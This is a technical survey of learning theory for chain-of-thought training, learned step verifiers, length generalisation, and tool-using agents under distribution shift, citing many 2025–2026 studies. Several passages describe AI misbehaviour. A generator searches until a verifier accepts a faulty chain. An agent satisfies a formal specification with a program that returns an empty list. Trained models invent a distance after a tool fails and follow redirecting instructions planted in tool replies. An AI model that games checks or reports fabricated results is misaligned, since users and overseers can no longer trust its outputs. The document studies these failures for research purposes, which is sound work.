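The proof is the same as before, except that a bad policy now matches n examples with probability at most e^(−nI). Suppose there are a million policies, and every policy that answers more than 1% of problems wrongly writes a different chain on at least half of all problems. Then I is at least 0.69, and about 25 chains are enough to be 95% confident that a policy matching all of them answers at most 1% of problems wrongly. With only final answers, the same guarantee takes about 1,700 examples.

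Altabaa and colleagues tested the measure on finite automata. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed set of states according to a table, and accepts the string if it finishes in a particular state. The chain lists the states it visits, so each chain reveals part of the table. For strings of 10 symbols, the theory predicted that one chain would be as informative as about 600 final answers when the goal is to make no errors. In simulations, learning from chains took 100 to 1,000 times fewer examples than learning from final answers. For a class of threshold policies, the theory predicted a factor of only six, and the simulations gave about five.

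If some policy in the class produced the data, chains never increase the number of examples needed, because I is always at least ε. Chains can do harm if no policy in the class can write them. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case where some policy gets every answer right but no policy reproduces any of the chains. All policies then have the same error on the chains, so training on them guarantees nothing, while training on the answers alone still works.

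All these theorems also assume one correct answer per problem. Hanneke and colleagues leave open how to treat tasks such as theorem proving, where many outputs are correct.

### Problems longer than any in the sample

These theorems assume that the problem distribution and the number of steps are the same in training and testing, so even a sample complexity that does not depend on T gives no guarantee for longer problems. Suppose the distribution consists of sums with numbers of up to five digits. A policy that adds these correctly and answers 0 to anything longer makes no errors on this distribution, so no test on it can distinguish that policy from one that correctly adds numbers of any length.

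Length generalisation is the ability to solve long problems after learning from shorter ones. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) defines it strictly. For any ε and δ, there must be a size n₀ and a number of examples such that a learner trained on that many problems of size up to n₀ has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error rate of at most ε at every size from n₀ upwards.

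They apply it to state space models, language models that compress all the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. This lets them process long texts with little compute. A transformer, the usual design, uses all the earlier text directly, so each new token takes more compute as the text grows.

The fixed memory also limits what a state space model can do alone. After the model reads a problem, everything it writes depends only on the contents of its memory. A memory of 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, but pairs of random 400-digit numbers have far more possible sums, so the model must get nearly all of them wrong. Writing out its reasoning does not help, because the reasoning passes through the same memory. A single tool call does not help either. Malach and colleagues prove that, without repeated tool use, the error rate of any such model on random additions approaches 100%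 as the numbers get longer.

The limit disappears if the model can call a memory tool as often as it needs. The tool has a pointer to one cell of an external memory, and the model can move the pointer left or right, read the cell or write to it. Malach and colleagues prove that for every task a computer can solve, there are training traces from which a simple learner achieves length generalisation.

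These traces record the operation of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table. The model's written thoughts record the machine's current state, and the model's commands move a pointer along the tape and read or write symbols. The table has one entry for each combination of state and symbol, so the learner can handle problems of any length once the traces have covered the entries those problems use. Adding two numbers by hand works similarly. Each column has only 200 possible cases, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry, and a 1,000-digit sum uses the same cases as a five-digit one.

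Developers can write such traces only if they already have an algorithm for the task. The proof also uses a learner that matches strings against the training data, so the theorem does not cover a network trained in the usual way.

The experiments do use ordinary training. Malach and colleagues trained small models on traces of long addition with numbers of up to five digits. Two models with fixed-size memory, Mamba (a state space model) and an LSTM (an older design), then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. This is a demanding test because a model that gets each digit right 99.9% of the time would get only 37% of such sums right. For other tasks, the table shows the longest problems on which each model's accuracy was at least 5%.

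| Task | Longest in training | Mamba | LSTM | Pythia (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 | 100% at 500 | 79% at 20 |
| Multiplying by a two-digit number | 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 | 100% at 100 | 12% at 14 |
| Evaluating a network of logical operations | 10 nodes | 98% at 1,000 | 100% at 1,000 | 5% at 1,000 |
| Tower of Hanoi puzzle | 8 disks | 49% at 12 | 100% at 8 | 100% at 8 |

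The Tower of Hanoi results are much weaker, even though Mamba's figure is the best of ten training attempts. The number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, from 255 for 8 disks to 4,095 for 12. When Malach and colleagues removed the tool or the written reasoning from the addition task, or allowed only one tool call, the models generalised little or not at all to longer numbers.

Another experiment used a programming task with less tidy traces. The bug was that the main function failed to pass a variable down through a network of other functions. Mamba and Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters were trained on about 100,000 recorded runs from each of three agents, with codebases of up to 16 functions. Two of the agents worked interactively, one following a fixed procedure and the other using a language model. The third read every file and then wrote all its changes at once. Pythia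 did better than Mamba on small codebases when the runs came from the language model. On codebases larger than any in training, Mamba kept much more of its accuracy than Pythia did, but only when it had learned from an interactive agent. These results support the claim that interaction matters, although neither model has a guarantee at sizes beyond those tested.

### Verifiers and generators that search

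Another way to make long chains more reliable is to have a verifier check each step. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study how many examples it takes to learn such a verifier. Their verifier takes a problem and the steps so far, and accepts or rejects the latest step. It accepts a chain if it accepts every step.

The simplest guarantee treats chains like any other sampled data. The learner receives chains from some distribution, each labelled with its first faulty step, and picks a verifier that gets them all right. For a class of N verifiers,

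(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

chains are enough for an error rate of at most ε on new chains from the same distribution. With a million verifiers, about 1,700 chains guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

An accurate verifier can still fail badly when a generator, the policy that writes the chains, keeps trying until one is accepted. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct chain and 1% of faulty ones, and only one in 100 of the generator's chains for a hard problem is correct. Out of 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 100 correct chains and 99 faulty ones, so the first accepted chain is faulty about half the time. If the generator cannot solve the problem at all, every accepted chain is faulty.

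That calculation assumes that the verifier's error rate stays at 1%, but the guarantee only covers chains drawn from the training distribution. A generator that learns which step the verifier rejected can change that step and try again. The revised chains do not come from the training distribution, and the verifier may accept a much larger share of the faulty ones. Balcan and colleagues point out that the verifier's feedback can cause this shift.

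Their stronger definition, "trustable" verification, requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned verifier accepts the correct chains and rejects every faulty chain, whatever its source, on all but a fraction ε of new problems. Outside that fraction, a generator will not find a faulty chain that the verifier accepts, however long it searches.

Learning this verifier can take surprisingly few examples if each problem has only a few correct chains and a trusted "gold standard" reasoner lists them all for every sampled problem. Any step that departs from the listed chains is then an example of a fault. The sample complexity formula is the same as for the simple verifier, but it counts problems instead of chains. For a million candidate verifiers, an ε of 5% and 95% confidence, it gives about 340 problems. However, the verifier learns to reject any valid proof that the reasoner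 would not have listed. There can also be an enormous number of faulty steps to check in training. If a step is any sequence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible steps.

Many problems have too many correct chains to list. If the learner sees just one random correct chain per problem, a safe method is to accept a chain only when every verifier consistent with the data accepts it. This method never accepts a faulty chain, but the bound on the number of examples it needs is proportional to N, the number of candidate verifiers, instead of ln N. With a million candidate verifiers, the bound is about 280 million examples for accepting at least 95% of the correct chains on 95% of problems.

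In the worst case, the number of examples needed must grow in proportion to the number of verifiers, N. Balcan and colleagues show this by dividing all possible chains into N groups, one of which is faulty, and letting each verifier reject a different group. A correct chain rules out only the verifier that rejects its group, so the learner has to see chains from a large share of the groups. Other classes of verifiers need far fewer examples for their size. If the verifiers differ only in which of n axioms they allow, there are 2ⁿ verifiers, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n.

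### Learning a verifier while the generator responds

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that chains come from a fixed distribution. The verifier judges one chain at a time, is then told the correct verdict, and must limit its total mistakes however the chains are chosen. If it follows the majority of the candidate verifiers that have been right so far, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so a class of a million candidates allows at most 19 mistakes.

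Some of those mistakes may involve accepting a faulty step. A verifier that must never do this has to reject any step that even one remaining candidate rejects. In the worst case, it wrongly rejects correct steps 999,999 times. Allowing it to accept a single faulty step reduces the worst-case total to about 1,400 mistakes.

A verifier that makes few mistakes can greatly improve a weak generator. Suppose a generator has a 10% chance of writing each next step correctly and needs 20 steps. Its chance of completing a correct chain unaided is 10⁻²⁰. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the generator retries after every rejection, it needs about 200 attempts in total. *Verify to Amplify* extends this to learned verifiers. For new problems from the same distribution, its theorem separately bounds the probability that the combined system writes a faulty chain and the probability that it answers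 "I don't know" instead of completing one. The bound on faulty chains depends on how many faulty steps the verifier accepts while it learns, and is zero if it never accepts one. The guarantee covers the generator used in training, including its responses to feedback. It may not hold for another generator, which would produce different chains for the verifier to check.

The verifier must also learn from the consequences of its own verdicts, for much the same reason that DAgger trains on the learner's own states. In one construction, wrongly rejecting a correct step makes the generator propose a particular faulty step that it would otherwise almost never write. A perfect verifier never triggers this behaviour, so recordings of its verdicts do not include the faulty step. A verifier trained on m such recordings must either reject a substantial share of correct steps or accept faulty ones at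 a rate of order d/m, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Interactive training reduces that rate to about 1/m, up to logarithmic factors. Foster and colleagues found no general advantage for interaction, but they measured total error, which does not distinguish accepting a faulty step from rejecting a correct one.

### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker such as Lean takes proofs written in a formal language and tests each step against fixed rules of inference, so it does not need training examples to be sound. If the rules are sound and the program applies them correctly, every statement whose proof it accepts follows from the axioms, no matter how the generator found the proof or how many attempts the checker rejected first.

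Some simpler tasks have similar checkers. To check a proposed solution to a logical formula, a program only has to substitute the values and confirm that every clause is true, even if the solution was very hard to find. A verifier learned from a checker's verdicts, as in *VeriBound*, can be wrong about new steps even when the checker itself is always right.

Formal checkers cannot process ordinary prose, so Balcan and colleagues study learned verifiers for it. To use a formal checker, someone must first translate the problem into a formal language, and the checker cannot verify that the translation captures what the user wanted. For example, if a user wants a program that sorts lists but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order, an agent can give a valid proof for a program that always returns an empty list.

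## When deployment problems, tools or feedback differ from training

A guarantee about average loss holds only for the distribution the sample was drawn from, whereas a proof checker's verdict holds wherever the proof came from. If the deployment distribution differs, the guarantee is still useful when developers can limit how far apart the two distributions are.

### How much the average can change

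Let P be the distribution the sample was drawn from and Q the distribution in deployment. P and Q may assign different probabilities to a set of problems, such as all requests that mention a refund. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest such difference over all possible sets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no problems in common.

When the distribution changes from P to Q, a policy's expected cost changes by

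C_Q(π) − C_P(π) = the sum over all problems x of [Q(x) − P(x)] × c(π, x)

Some problems are more common under Q, and their increases add up to exactly TV(P, Q). The other problems become rarer by the same total, because the probabilities in each distribution add up to 1. Expected cost rises most if every problem that became more common has the maximum cost, H, and every problem that became rarer costs nothing. Therefore

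|C_Q(π) − C_P(π)| ≤ H × TV(P, Q)

Suppose an agent fails on 20% of 1,000 test problems, which gives a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points, and the total variation distance between test and deployment is at most 0.05. Its failure rate in deployment is then at most 29.3%. More test problems would reduce the 4.3 points but not the 5 points added for the shift.

The success rate can change by as much as the bound allows. In the earlier example of a policy that solves only problems of kind A, the share of these problems falls from 90% to 10%, and problems of kind B replace them. The distance is 0.8, and the success rate falls by 80 points.

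Developers rarely know the distance between the old and new runs. A classifier that tells old from new gives only a lower limit on it, as with the reasoning steps in *VeriBound*, so a result no better than chance does not prove that the distance is small. Total variation also counts harmless differences. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists changes that should not matter to a robust agent, such as a new date format or a new order of fields in a database's reply. If every reply changes in this way, the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous, even if the agent succeeds as often as before.

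### What each correction has to know

Importance weighting corrects the sample average for the change in frequencies by multiplying the cost of each sampled problem by w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). Under P, the expected weighted cost is the sum of P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × c(π, x), which equals C_Q(π), so the weighted average is unbiased. In the example with kinds A and B, problems of kind A get a weight of 1/9 and problems of kind B get a weight of 9. The weighted average is noisy because a single failure can now count as 9 instead of 1, and Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 problems grows from 4.3 to 39 points. Only about 100 of the 1,000 problems are of kind B, and weighting could not help if the sample contained none.

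The method requires the ratio Q(x)/P(x) for every sampled problem. *Leveraging Structural Uncertainty for Decision Making* (Liu, 2026) studies policies that make one choice per problem. The ratio can be estimated from problems and actions in the old and new settings, without rewards from the new setting, as long as the same action on the same problem still earns the same reward. In 1,260 test conditions where both problems and actions changed, a method that corrected for both changes did best when it was given the true ratio. When it had to estimate the ratio, a method designed only for changed actions did better.

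Long runs make the weights harder to use, because a run's weight includes one factor for each tool response. If each of 30 responses is 1.1 times as likely in deployment as in training, the run's weight is about 17.

Domain-adaptation bounds use a distance that depends only on differences relevant to the policy class. The classical version applies to policies whose answers are right or wrong. Let d be the largest change, between P and Q, in how often any two policies in the class disagree. Let π* be the policy with the lowest combined error on P and Q, and call that combined error λ.

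1. On Q, a learned policy π can be wrong only where π* is wrong or where π and π* disagree.
2. They disagree on Q at most d more often than on P.
3. On P, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives

error of π on Q ≤ error of π on P + d + λ

Developers can estimate d without the correct answers to deployment problems, but λ depends on those answers. Suppose 30% of users ask about a discount that has just changed, and nothing in the policy's input reveals the change. The questions are the same as before, so d is 0. But any answer about the discount is wrong either before or after the change, so λ is at least 0.3.

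Distributionally robust training needs no data from deployment. Developers specify a set of possible deployment distributions and train a policy to minimise its highest expected loss across the set. The guarantee covers every distribution in the set, so its value depends on the choice of set. If the set contains everything within a total variation distance of 0.05 from P, the worst case adds 5 percentage points to the failure rate of every policy, except those that never fail or almost always fail, so robust training picks the same policy as ordinary training.

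Robust training can pick a different policy from ordinary training when the set of possible shifts is defined more specifically. Suppose again that 90% of the training problems are of kind A. A specialist policy fails on 2% of kind A and 60% of kind B, while an all-round policy fails on 8% of each. Ordinary training picks the specialist because its average failure rate is lower, at 7.8%. If the proportions of A and B can change freely, robust training picks the all-round policy because its worst case is 8%, compared with 60% for the specialist. This works only if developers know which kinds of problem exist and have enough samples of each.

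### Thirty chances to diverge

An agent can meet unfamiliar conditions every time a tool responds. Suppose that, after any given history, the distribution of the next response in deployment is within a total variation distance of 0.02 of the one in training. We can then pair a training run with a deployment run on the same problem so that, as long as their histories match, their next responses match with probability at least 0.98. All 30 responses in a run match with probability at least 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. The runs may therefore diverge with probability up to

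1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

The failure rate can rise by as much as 45 percentage points. Limiting the rise to 5 points would require a distance of at most about 0.0017 at each step. The argument resembles the one for compounding errors in imitation learning, but here the divergence comes from the tools rather than from the learner's mistakes.

A run that diverges can still succeed. If the agent succeeds in 80% of such runs, its failure rate rises by at most about 9 points. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) tests this resilience by rejecting tool calls at random with probability 0.1 or 0.3. Tasks with more slots to fill and more decoys were particularly sensitive to these rejections.

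Live tools also change without notice. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls over 77 days to tools on 16 servers that used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. From day 22 onwards, the same seven tools behaved differently from the first day, but no server's recorded version changed, so monitoring version numbers alone would have missed all seven changes. An agent may also miss such changes if the new responses look normal. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

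### Shift that deployment causes

Deploying an agent can change the distribution of problems it receives. Suppose an agent fails on 5% of simple requests and 50% of hard ones, and hard requests make up 20% of the test, so its expected failure rate is 14%. If users learn to trust the agent and bring it more hard requests, until these are half of the total, the expected failure rate rises to 27.5% without any change in the agent. Tool owners may also adapt, for example by limiting automated calls or redesigning their interfaces.

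Researchers call this problem performative prediction. Let D(π) be the problem distribution that results from deploying policy π. Developers want to know a new policy's loss on D(new), but their data comes from D(old). If they knew the switch would move the distribution by at most s in total variation, they could add H × s to the margin. But s depends on how people will react to a policy they have not yet used.

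Retraining on fresh data may not solve the problem, because the retrained policy can change the distribution again. The usual proofs that repeated retraining converges assume that the distribution depends only weakly on the policy and that the loss is smooth and strongly convex. The theorem for DAgger also assumes strong convexity. A trial with a small share of users would reveal some of their reactions, but tool owners may not respond until agents make up much of their traffic.

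### A controlled test of four kinds of shift

The bounds above do not predict which changes a trained agent will withstand. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with such changes in OpenAgent, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They built a sandbox around a database of places in Beijing and replaced the names and phone numbers with random strings, so that a model could not answer from memory. The sandbox has twelve tools, which look up information or calculate distances and ticket prices. One finds a place's coordinates from its name, another finds its phone number from its coordinates, and a third finds its name from its phone number. None of these three works in reverse, so an agent needs two calls to find a phone number from a name.

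Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from 2024 with 7 billion parameters, on 6,050 tasks of one to six steps. They trained one copy by SFT on successful runs and another by RL, with a reward mainly for correct answers. For the test they used 880 tasks about places that were not in the training database. They then introduced four kinds of shift:

- Queries: vague wording, irrelevant text or missing information.
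- Tools: new names, misleading names, new rules or a reversed order of lookups.
- Observations: new formats, empty replies, errors or instructions to do something else.
- Domain: a medical setting with new requests, tools and responses but the same underlying structure.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved at the end of training. For experiments in which Lv and colleagues changed one tool at a time, it gives the average over the tools.

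| Change | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Vague wording | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Irrelevant text around the request | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Synonym as the tool's name | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Random code as the tool's name | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar name on a tool with a new function | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| New rule for calculating ticket prices | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Reversed order of lookups | 39.7 | 43.6 |
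| Reply in a new format | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Empty reply | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Error message | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Instruction to use another tool | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Instruction to use a new setting | 57.6 | 83.7 |
| Medical setting | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The RL model held up much better than the SFT model under most changes to tools and their replies. When a reply contained an instruction to use another tool, the RL model lost about 2 points and the SFT model 25. In the test with misleading names, a familiar tool had a new function, stated in its description, and a different tool did its old job. The SFT model often called the familiar tool for that job anyway.

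Lv and colleagues suggest that SFT on clean, successful runs teaches a model to continue its plan whatever reply it gets, whereas RL penalises a model for ignoring errors. The results fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly. However, RL was less robust than SFT to irrelevant text around the request, which lowered the RL model's score by 30 points and the SFT model's by only 7.

Further training sometimes made a model less robust while its ordinary test score improved. Between steps 160 and 240 of RL, accuracy rose from 81.8% to 91.5% under unchanged conditions but fell from 78.5% to 67.5% when the distance tool required a new setting. A developer comparing the two versions on a sample from the training distribution would have picked the later one, and a guarantee for that distribution would have supported the choice.

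Both trained models did much worse when the order of lookups was reversed. The tools that had led from name to coordinates, from coordinates to phone number and from phone number to name now worked in the opposite direction. Their descriptions stated the new order, but the trained models often followed the old one. The SFT model's success rate fell by 43 percentage points and the RL model's by 48. The untrained model's rate fell by only 9 points, from 29.3% to 20.2%, but it still solved only about half as many reversed tasks as the trained models did. The RL model also made fewer calls per reversed task, 1.8 instead of 2.7.

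Some tasks had no solution because the request lacked necessary information or an essential tool had failed and had no substitute. When a tool failed, the untrained model refused to answer 12.2% of the time and the SFT model 0.2%. In one run, the SFT model gave a distance as if the failed tool had returned it. The RL model sometimes refused, but in another run it noted the failure and then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. Every training task had an answer, and refusing earned no reward.

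To check whether the sandbox had caused these patterns, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live service for driving distances and trained both models again. They saw the same trends.

### Training on altered runs

Lv and colleagues then changed the SFT data so that altered runs made up 30% of it. Some of these runs used new tool names and descriptions. Others contained unexpected feedback followed by a suitable correction, or a fatal error followed by a refusal. The table shows results on one difficult test from each of four groups. The first three result columns give the percentage of baseline accuracy the model lost, and the last gives how often it refused an impossible task.

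| Altered runs in the SFT data | Misleading name | Redirected call | Reversed order | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 0.2 |
| New names only | 14.9 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| Unexpected feedback only | 30.1 | 3.2 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Fatal errors only | 38.9 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 99.2 |
| All three | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 99.6 |

These losses are relative. The 50.4% loss, for example, is a fall in accuracy from 82.3% to 40.8%, or 41.5 points, when the ticket-price tool's name became misleading. The figures for redirected calls and reversed order do not match the study's detailed results, which imply that SFT lost 52% of its accuracy under reversed order, not 28%, so the size of that improvement is uncertain. The refusal result is clearer, because a model that reached 100% by refusing everything would have failed the solvable tests in the other columns.

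The altered runs widen the training distribution, but the policy's performance still depends on it. Let C_D and C_G be the policy's expected losses on the original distribution D and the distribution of altered tasks G. Its expected loss on the mixture is 0.7 × C_D + 0.3 × C_G, so C_G is at most the mixture loss divided by 0.3. For example, a policy that fails on 3% of the mixture fails on at most 10% of the altered tasks. This limit applies only to the kinds of alteration in G.

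The results for single kinds of alteration mostly fit this account. Training on fatal errors taught the model to refuse but barely helped with redirected calls, and training on unexpected feedback did the reverse. Training on new names also seems to have helped with reversed order, perhaps because the model had to read the tool descriptions. Lv and colleagues generated the alterations without using the exact variations in the test, but the kinds overlap. For example, they list redirection to another tool as a form of unexpected feedback, and it is also one of the tests.

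The gains from RL on tool failures also shrank on tasks unlike those used in training. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter model on retail customer-service tasks in which tools failed or returned corrupted data. Its success rate on new retail tasks with failures rose 6.3 points, from 20.1% to 26.4%, but the gain was only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a separate function-calling benchmark.

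An agent can also gather information about the current environment while it works. Chen and colleagues gave the untrained model a record of which tools could replace one another and which failures it could usually recover from. This raised its success rate on the same retail tasks from 20.1% to 36.9%, more than RL alone did. They updated the record after each run based on whether the task had succeeded, so this version needs reliable feedback in deployment.

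Checking calls against the current interface requires less feedback. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies renamed parameters, outdated examples and distracting extra tools. A program that repairs faulty calls raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 71.7% to 81.3% on one benchmark and from 58.0% to 80.5% on another, without retraining. It helped because a validator could detect most of the faulty calls. Such a validator cannot detect when a tool returns a plausible but wrong value.

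### Larger and newer models

Qwen2.5-7B is small, and Lv and colleagues trained it on one narrow type of task, so larger general models may not lose as much. Chen and colleagues also tested seven open-weight models on ten sets of tasks. The test was deliberately severe. Each call had a 40% chance of failing or returning a corrupted reply, with a limit of five random faults per run. Success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points, although some of the smallest falls could be chance.

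Larger models' scores sometimes fell less. On one set of retail tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 56.1% to 15.8%, while Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, fell from 57.9% to 42.1%. But size did not reliably prevent large drops, as GLM-4.7, another large model, fell from 77.5% to 38.5% on function calls.

The evidence from the MAVEN benchmark is harder to interpret. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) introduced it as an out-of-distribution test, with 100 problem templates in mathematics and physics. The agent must do all calculations with tools and may call only one tool per response. GPT-5 solved 32% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 70%. On customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, GPT-5 scored 81.1% for retail and 96.7% for telecoms.

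This contrast does not isolate the effect of a distribution shift, because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and rules. GPT-5's training data is not public, so it is unclear whether it was trained on similar problems. The one-call rule may explain part of its low score, since stronger models sometimes broke the rule. GPT-5 scored 66% inside a program that divides each problem into steps and checks the results. About half of its original failures therefore did not come from a basic inability to solve the problems.

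The company CoreThink AI developed both that program and the benchmark. Combined with an open model, the program tops the table at 71%, but its one-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 problems could easily be chance. In *MAVEN*, a rewritten version of the paper, Ghugarkar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) call the benchmark a stress test and acknowledge that the one-call rule may disadvantage some models. The two versions also describe different scoring rules. In the 2025 version, the evaluators reconstructed runs that broke the rules and scored them like the others. In the 2026 version, such runs do not count as successes, yet the scores are identical.

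*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on tools that change. It has 1,588 tasks in 42 domains and six successive versions of the tools. From one version to the next, some tools get new names or parameters, split into several tools or merge into one, but every task remains possible. The best system, GPT-5.5 inside the Codex agent software, completed 42.3% of the test tasks. Gemini-3.6-Flash completed 41.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 30.0%. These are overall success rates and do not show how much the changes lowered each model's success rate.

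Qiao and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2. The model's success rate rose as they removed irrelevant and outdated tools from its list, but also showing it the best sequence of calls did not raise it further. Its main difficulty was therefore finding the right current tools and using them correctly. In the reversed-order test, by contrast, the small model's plan was wrong.

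Some agents store written instructions from earlier runs, and these can become outdated just as an SFT model's learned behaviour can. Qiao and colleagues tested four methods for learning such instructions. All four helped on the first version of the tools, but one did worse than no instructions on the third and fifth versions. The damage can be small, however. With their own method, GPT-5.5 completed 39.6% of tasks when they never updated its instructions and 40.8% when they updated them after each change.

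Newer models also share the SFT model's tendency to act on what it expects instead of on tool outputs. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks. In 21 of the runs with everyday apps and 28 of the runs with simulated household tasks, the agent had either not looked up information it needed or overlooked information it already had. Adding a second agent that checks the environment before any action that would change it raised GPT-5-mini's success rate on the harder app tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 10.8 points, which suggests that the problem is smaller in stronger models but still present.

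Lv and colleagues' study is therefore more useful for identifying kinds of failure to look for than for estimating how large those failures would be in a frontier model. Its most serious result is that both SFT and RL fail when the order of lookups is reversed. This result still needs to be tested on newer models, because their benchmarks change names, interfaces and replies but do not reverse which tool depends on which.

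## Transfer to new tasks and environments

Lv and colleagues changed parts of a single sandbox, but developers also use agents in environments that were absent from training, such as a new customer's booking system with its own tools, replies and kinds of request. The distributions of old and new problems may then barely overlap, so their total variation distance is close to 1 and the bounds for shifted distributions are vacuous. Learning theory can still give a guarantee if the new environment is drawn from the same distribution over environments as the training ones.

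### Environments as the unit of sampling

The two-level model assumes a distribution over environments and, within each environment, a distribution over problems. Let C_E(π) be the expected cost of policy π in environment E. The goal is to bound the average of C_E(π) over the distribution of environments. The data are n sampled environments, with m problems sampled from each.

Take a policy that developers fixed in advance, with costs between 0 and 1. Problems from the same environment share tools and feedback, so their costs are related, but the average costs of separate environments are independent. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies with n equal to the number of environments. For five environments and 95% confidence, the margin is

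√( ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 5) ) ≈ 0.61

or 61 percentage points. It stays at 61 points whether developers test the policy on 100 problems per environment or on a million. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 740 environments. If developers also use the environments to choose the best of a million policies, it takes about 3,500.

Hoeffding's bound is cautious, but the ordinary standard error has the same weakness. The variance of the overall average is

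(variance between environments) / n + (variance within environments) / nm

Suppose a policy fails on half of all problems, and its failure rate varies between environments with a standard deviation of 25 points. If we test it on 200 problems in each of 5 environments, the standard error of its estimated overall failure rate is 11.3 points. Unlimited problems from those 5 environments would only reduce this to 11.2. If the 1,000 problems came from 1,000 different environments, the standard error would be 1.6 points.

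Random sampling is also harder to defend as an assumption for environments than for problems, because researchers pick environments that are available, well known and easy to score, and nobody has a list of all the environments an agent might meet. Miller assumes that test questions come from an unseen super-population. Generalising to new environments requires the same assumption about environments, with perhaps five of them in the sample.

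### Learning a shared starting point

Developers can often collect some problems in the new environment and train the policy further. Training on earlier environments is then useful if it reduces the number of new problems required. Jonathan Baxter developed the theory of this kind of transfer in the 1990s and later put the papers online. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020) uses character recognition as an example. Recognising each character is a separate task, but one preprocessor that extracts useful features from images can serve all of them. Each character corresponds to an environment in the two-level model, although Baxter calls it a task and uses "environment" for the whole family of tasks.

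The preprocessor is an inductive bias because it narrows the set of policies a learner will consider. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) proves that if a restricted class works well on enough training tasks, it will also work well for learning new tasks from the same source. The theorem requires both enough tasks and enough examples of each, and extra examples do not make up for too few tasks.

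*Learning Model Bias* (2019) bounds the number of examples needed per task, when a learner trains on n tasks together, by a constant times

a + b/n

Here b measures the examples needed to learn what the tasks share, which are divided among the tasks, and a measures the examples needed to learn what is particular to each task. If a is 100, b is 10,000 and the constant is 1, a single task needs 10,100 examples. Ten tasks need 1,100 each and a hundred need 200 each, but the number per task stays above 100 however many tasks there are.

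In 2014 Pentina and Lampert gave the theory a PAC-Bayes form. The learner uses the training environments to choose a prior, then starts from that prior in the new environment. One part of the bound covers the problems within each environment, and another covers the choice of prior. With the standard PAC-Bayes formula and five environments, the part for the choice of prior is 73 points even if the environments have no influence on that choice. It reaches 100 points when the divergence, which measures that influence, is 4.7, roughly the information needed to pick one of 110 equally likely priors. Fine-tuning a language model usually involves a far more detailed choice. This theory therefore cannot guarantee that training on five environments will work, although it may.

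### Solvers on larger problems and other families

For solvers, a problem family, such as set cover or facility location, plays the role of an environment. Most research stays within one family. Rice formalised algorithm selection in 1976 as a mapping from a problem's features to the algorithm best suited to it. SATzilla, which won medals at competitions in 2007 and 2009, learns to choose one solver for each logical formula. Around 2000, Lagoudakis and Littman studied policies that choose again at each subproblem, for example by sorting different parts of a list with different methods.

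*Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Adriaensen, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2022) defines its field by generalisation. A learned policy must carry experience from some runs to others on problems from the same distribution, so a method that tunes itself afresh on every problem does not count. In AI planning, learned policies that switched between search heuristics during a run could beat even a perfect selector limited to one heuristic per problem.

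In 2019 Gasse, Chételat and colleagues trained a graph neural network to choose branching variables. They represented an integer program as a graph, with a node for each variable and each constraint and a link wherever a variable appears in a constraint. The same weights process every node, so the network accepts programs of any size. It learned by imitating strong branching, a slow rule that tries out candidate splits before choosing one. The trained networks also improved on expert-designed rules in the solver SCIP when the problems were much larger than those in training. But they trained a separate network for each family of problems, and *Learning to Branch* had already shown that a good setting for one family can be poor for another.

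Zarpellon and colleagues addressed this in 2021 by using features of the search tree, which have the same meaning in every family. They trained one policy on a varied collection of programs, and it built smaller trees on unseen programs than the earlier design did. In 2024 Li, Kulkarni and colleagues used a language model to write many new families of problems. Training on these families improved results on unseen problems, including public benchmarks. Both results fit the two-level model, in which variety between families matters more than extra problems within a family, but neither has a guarantee.

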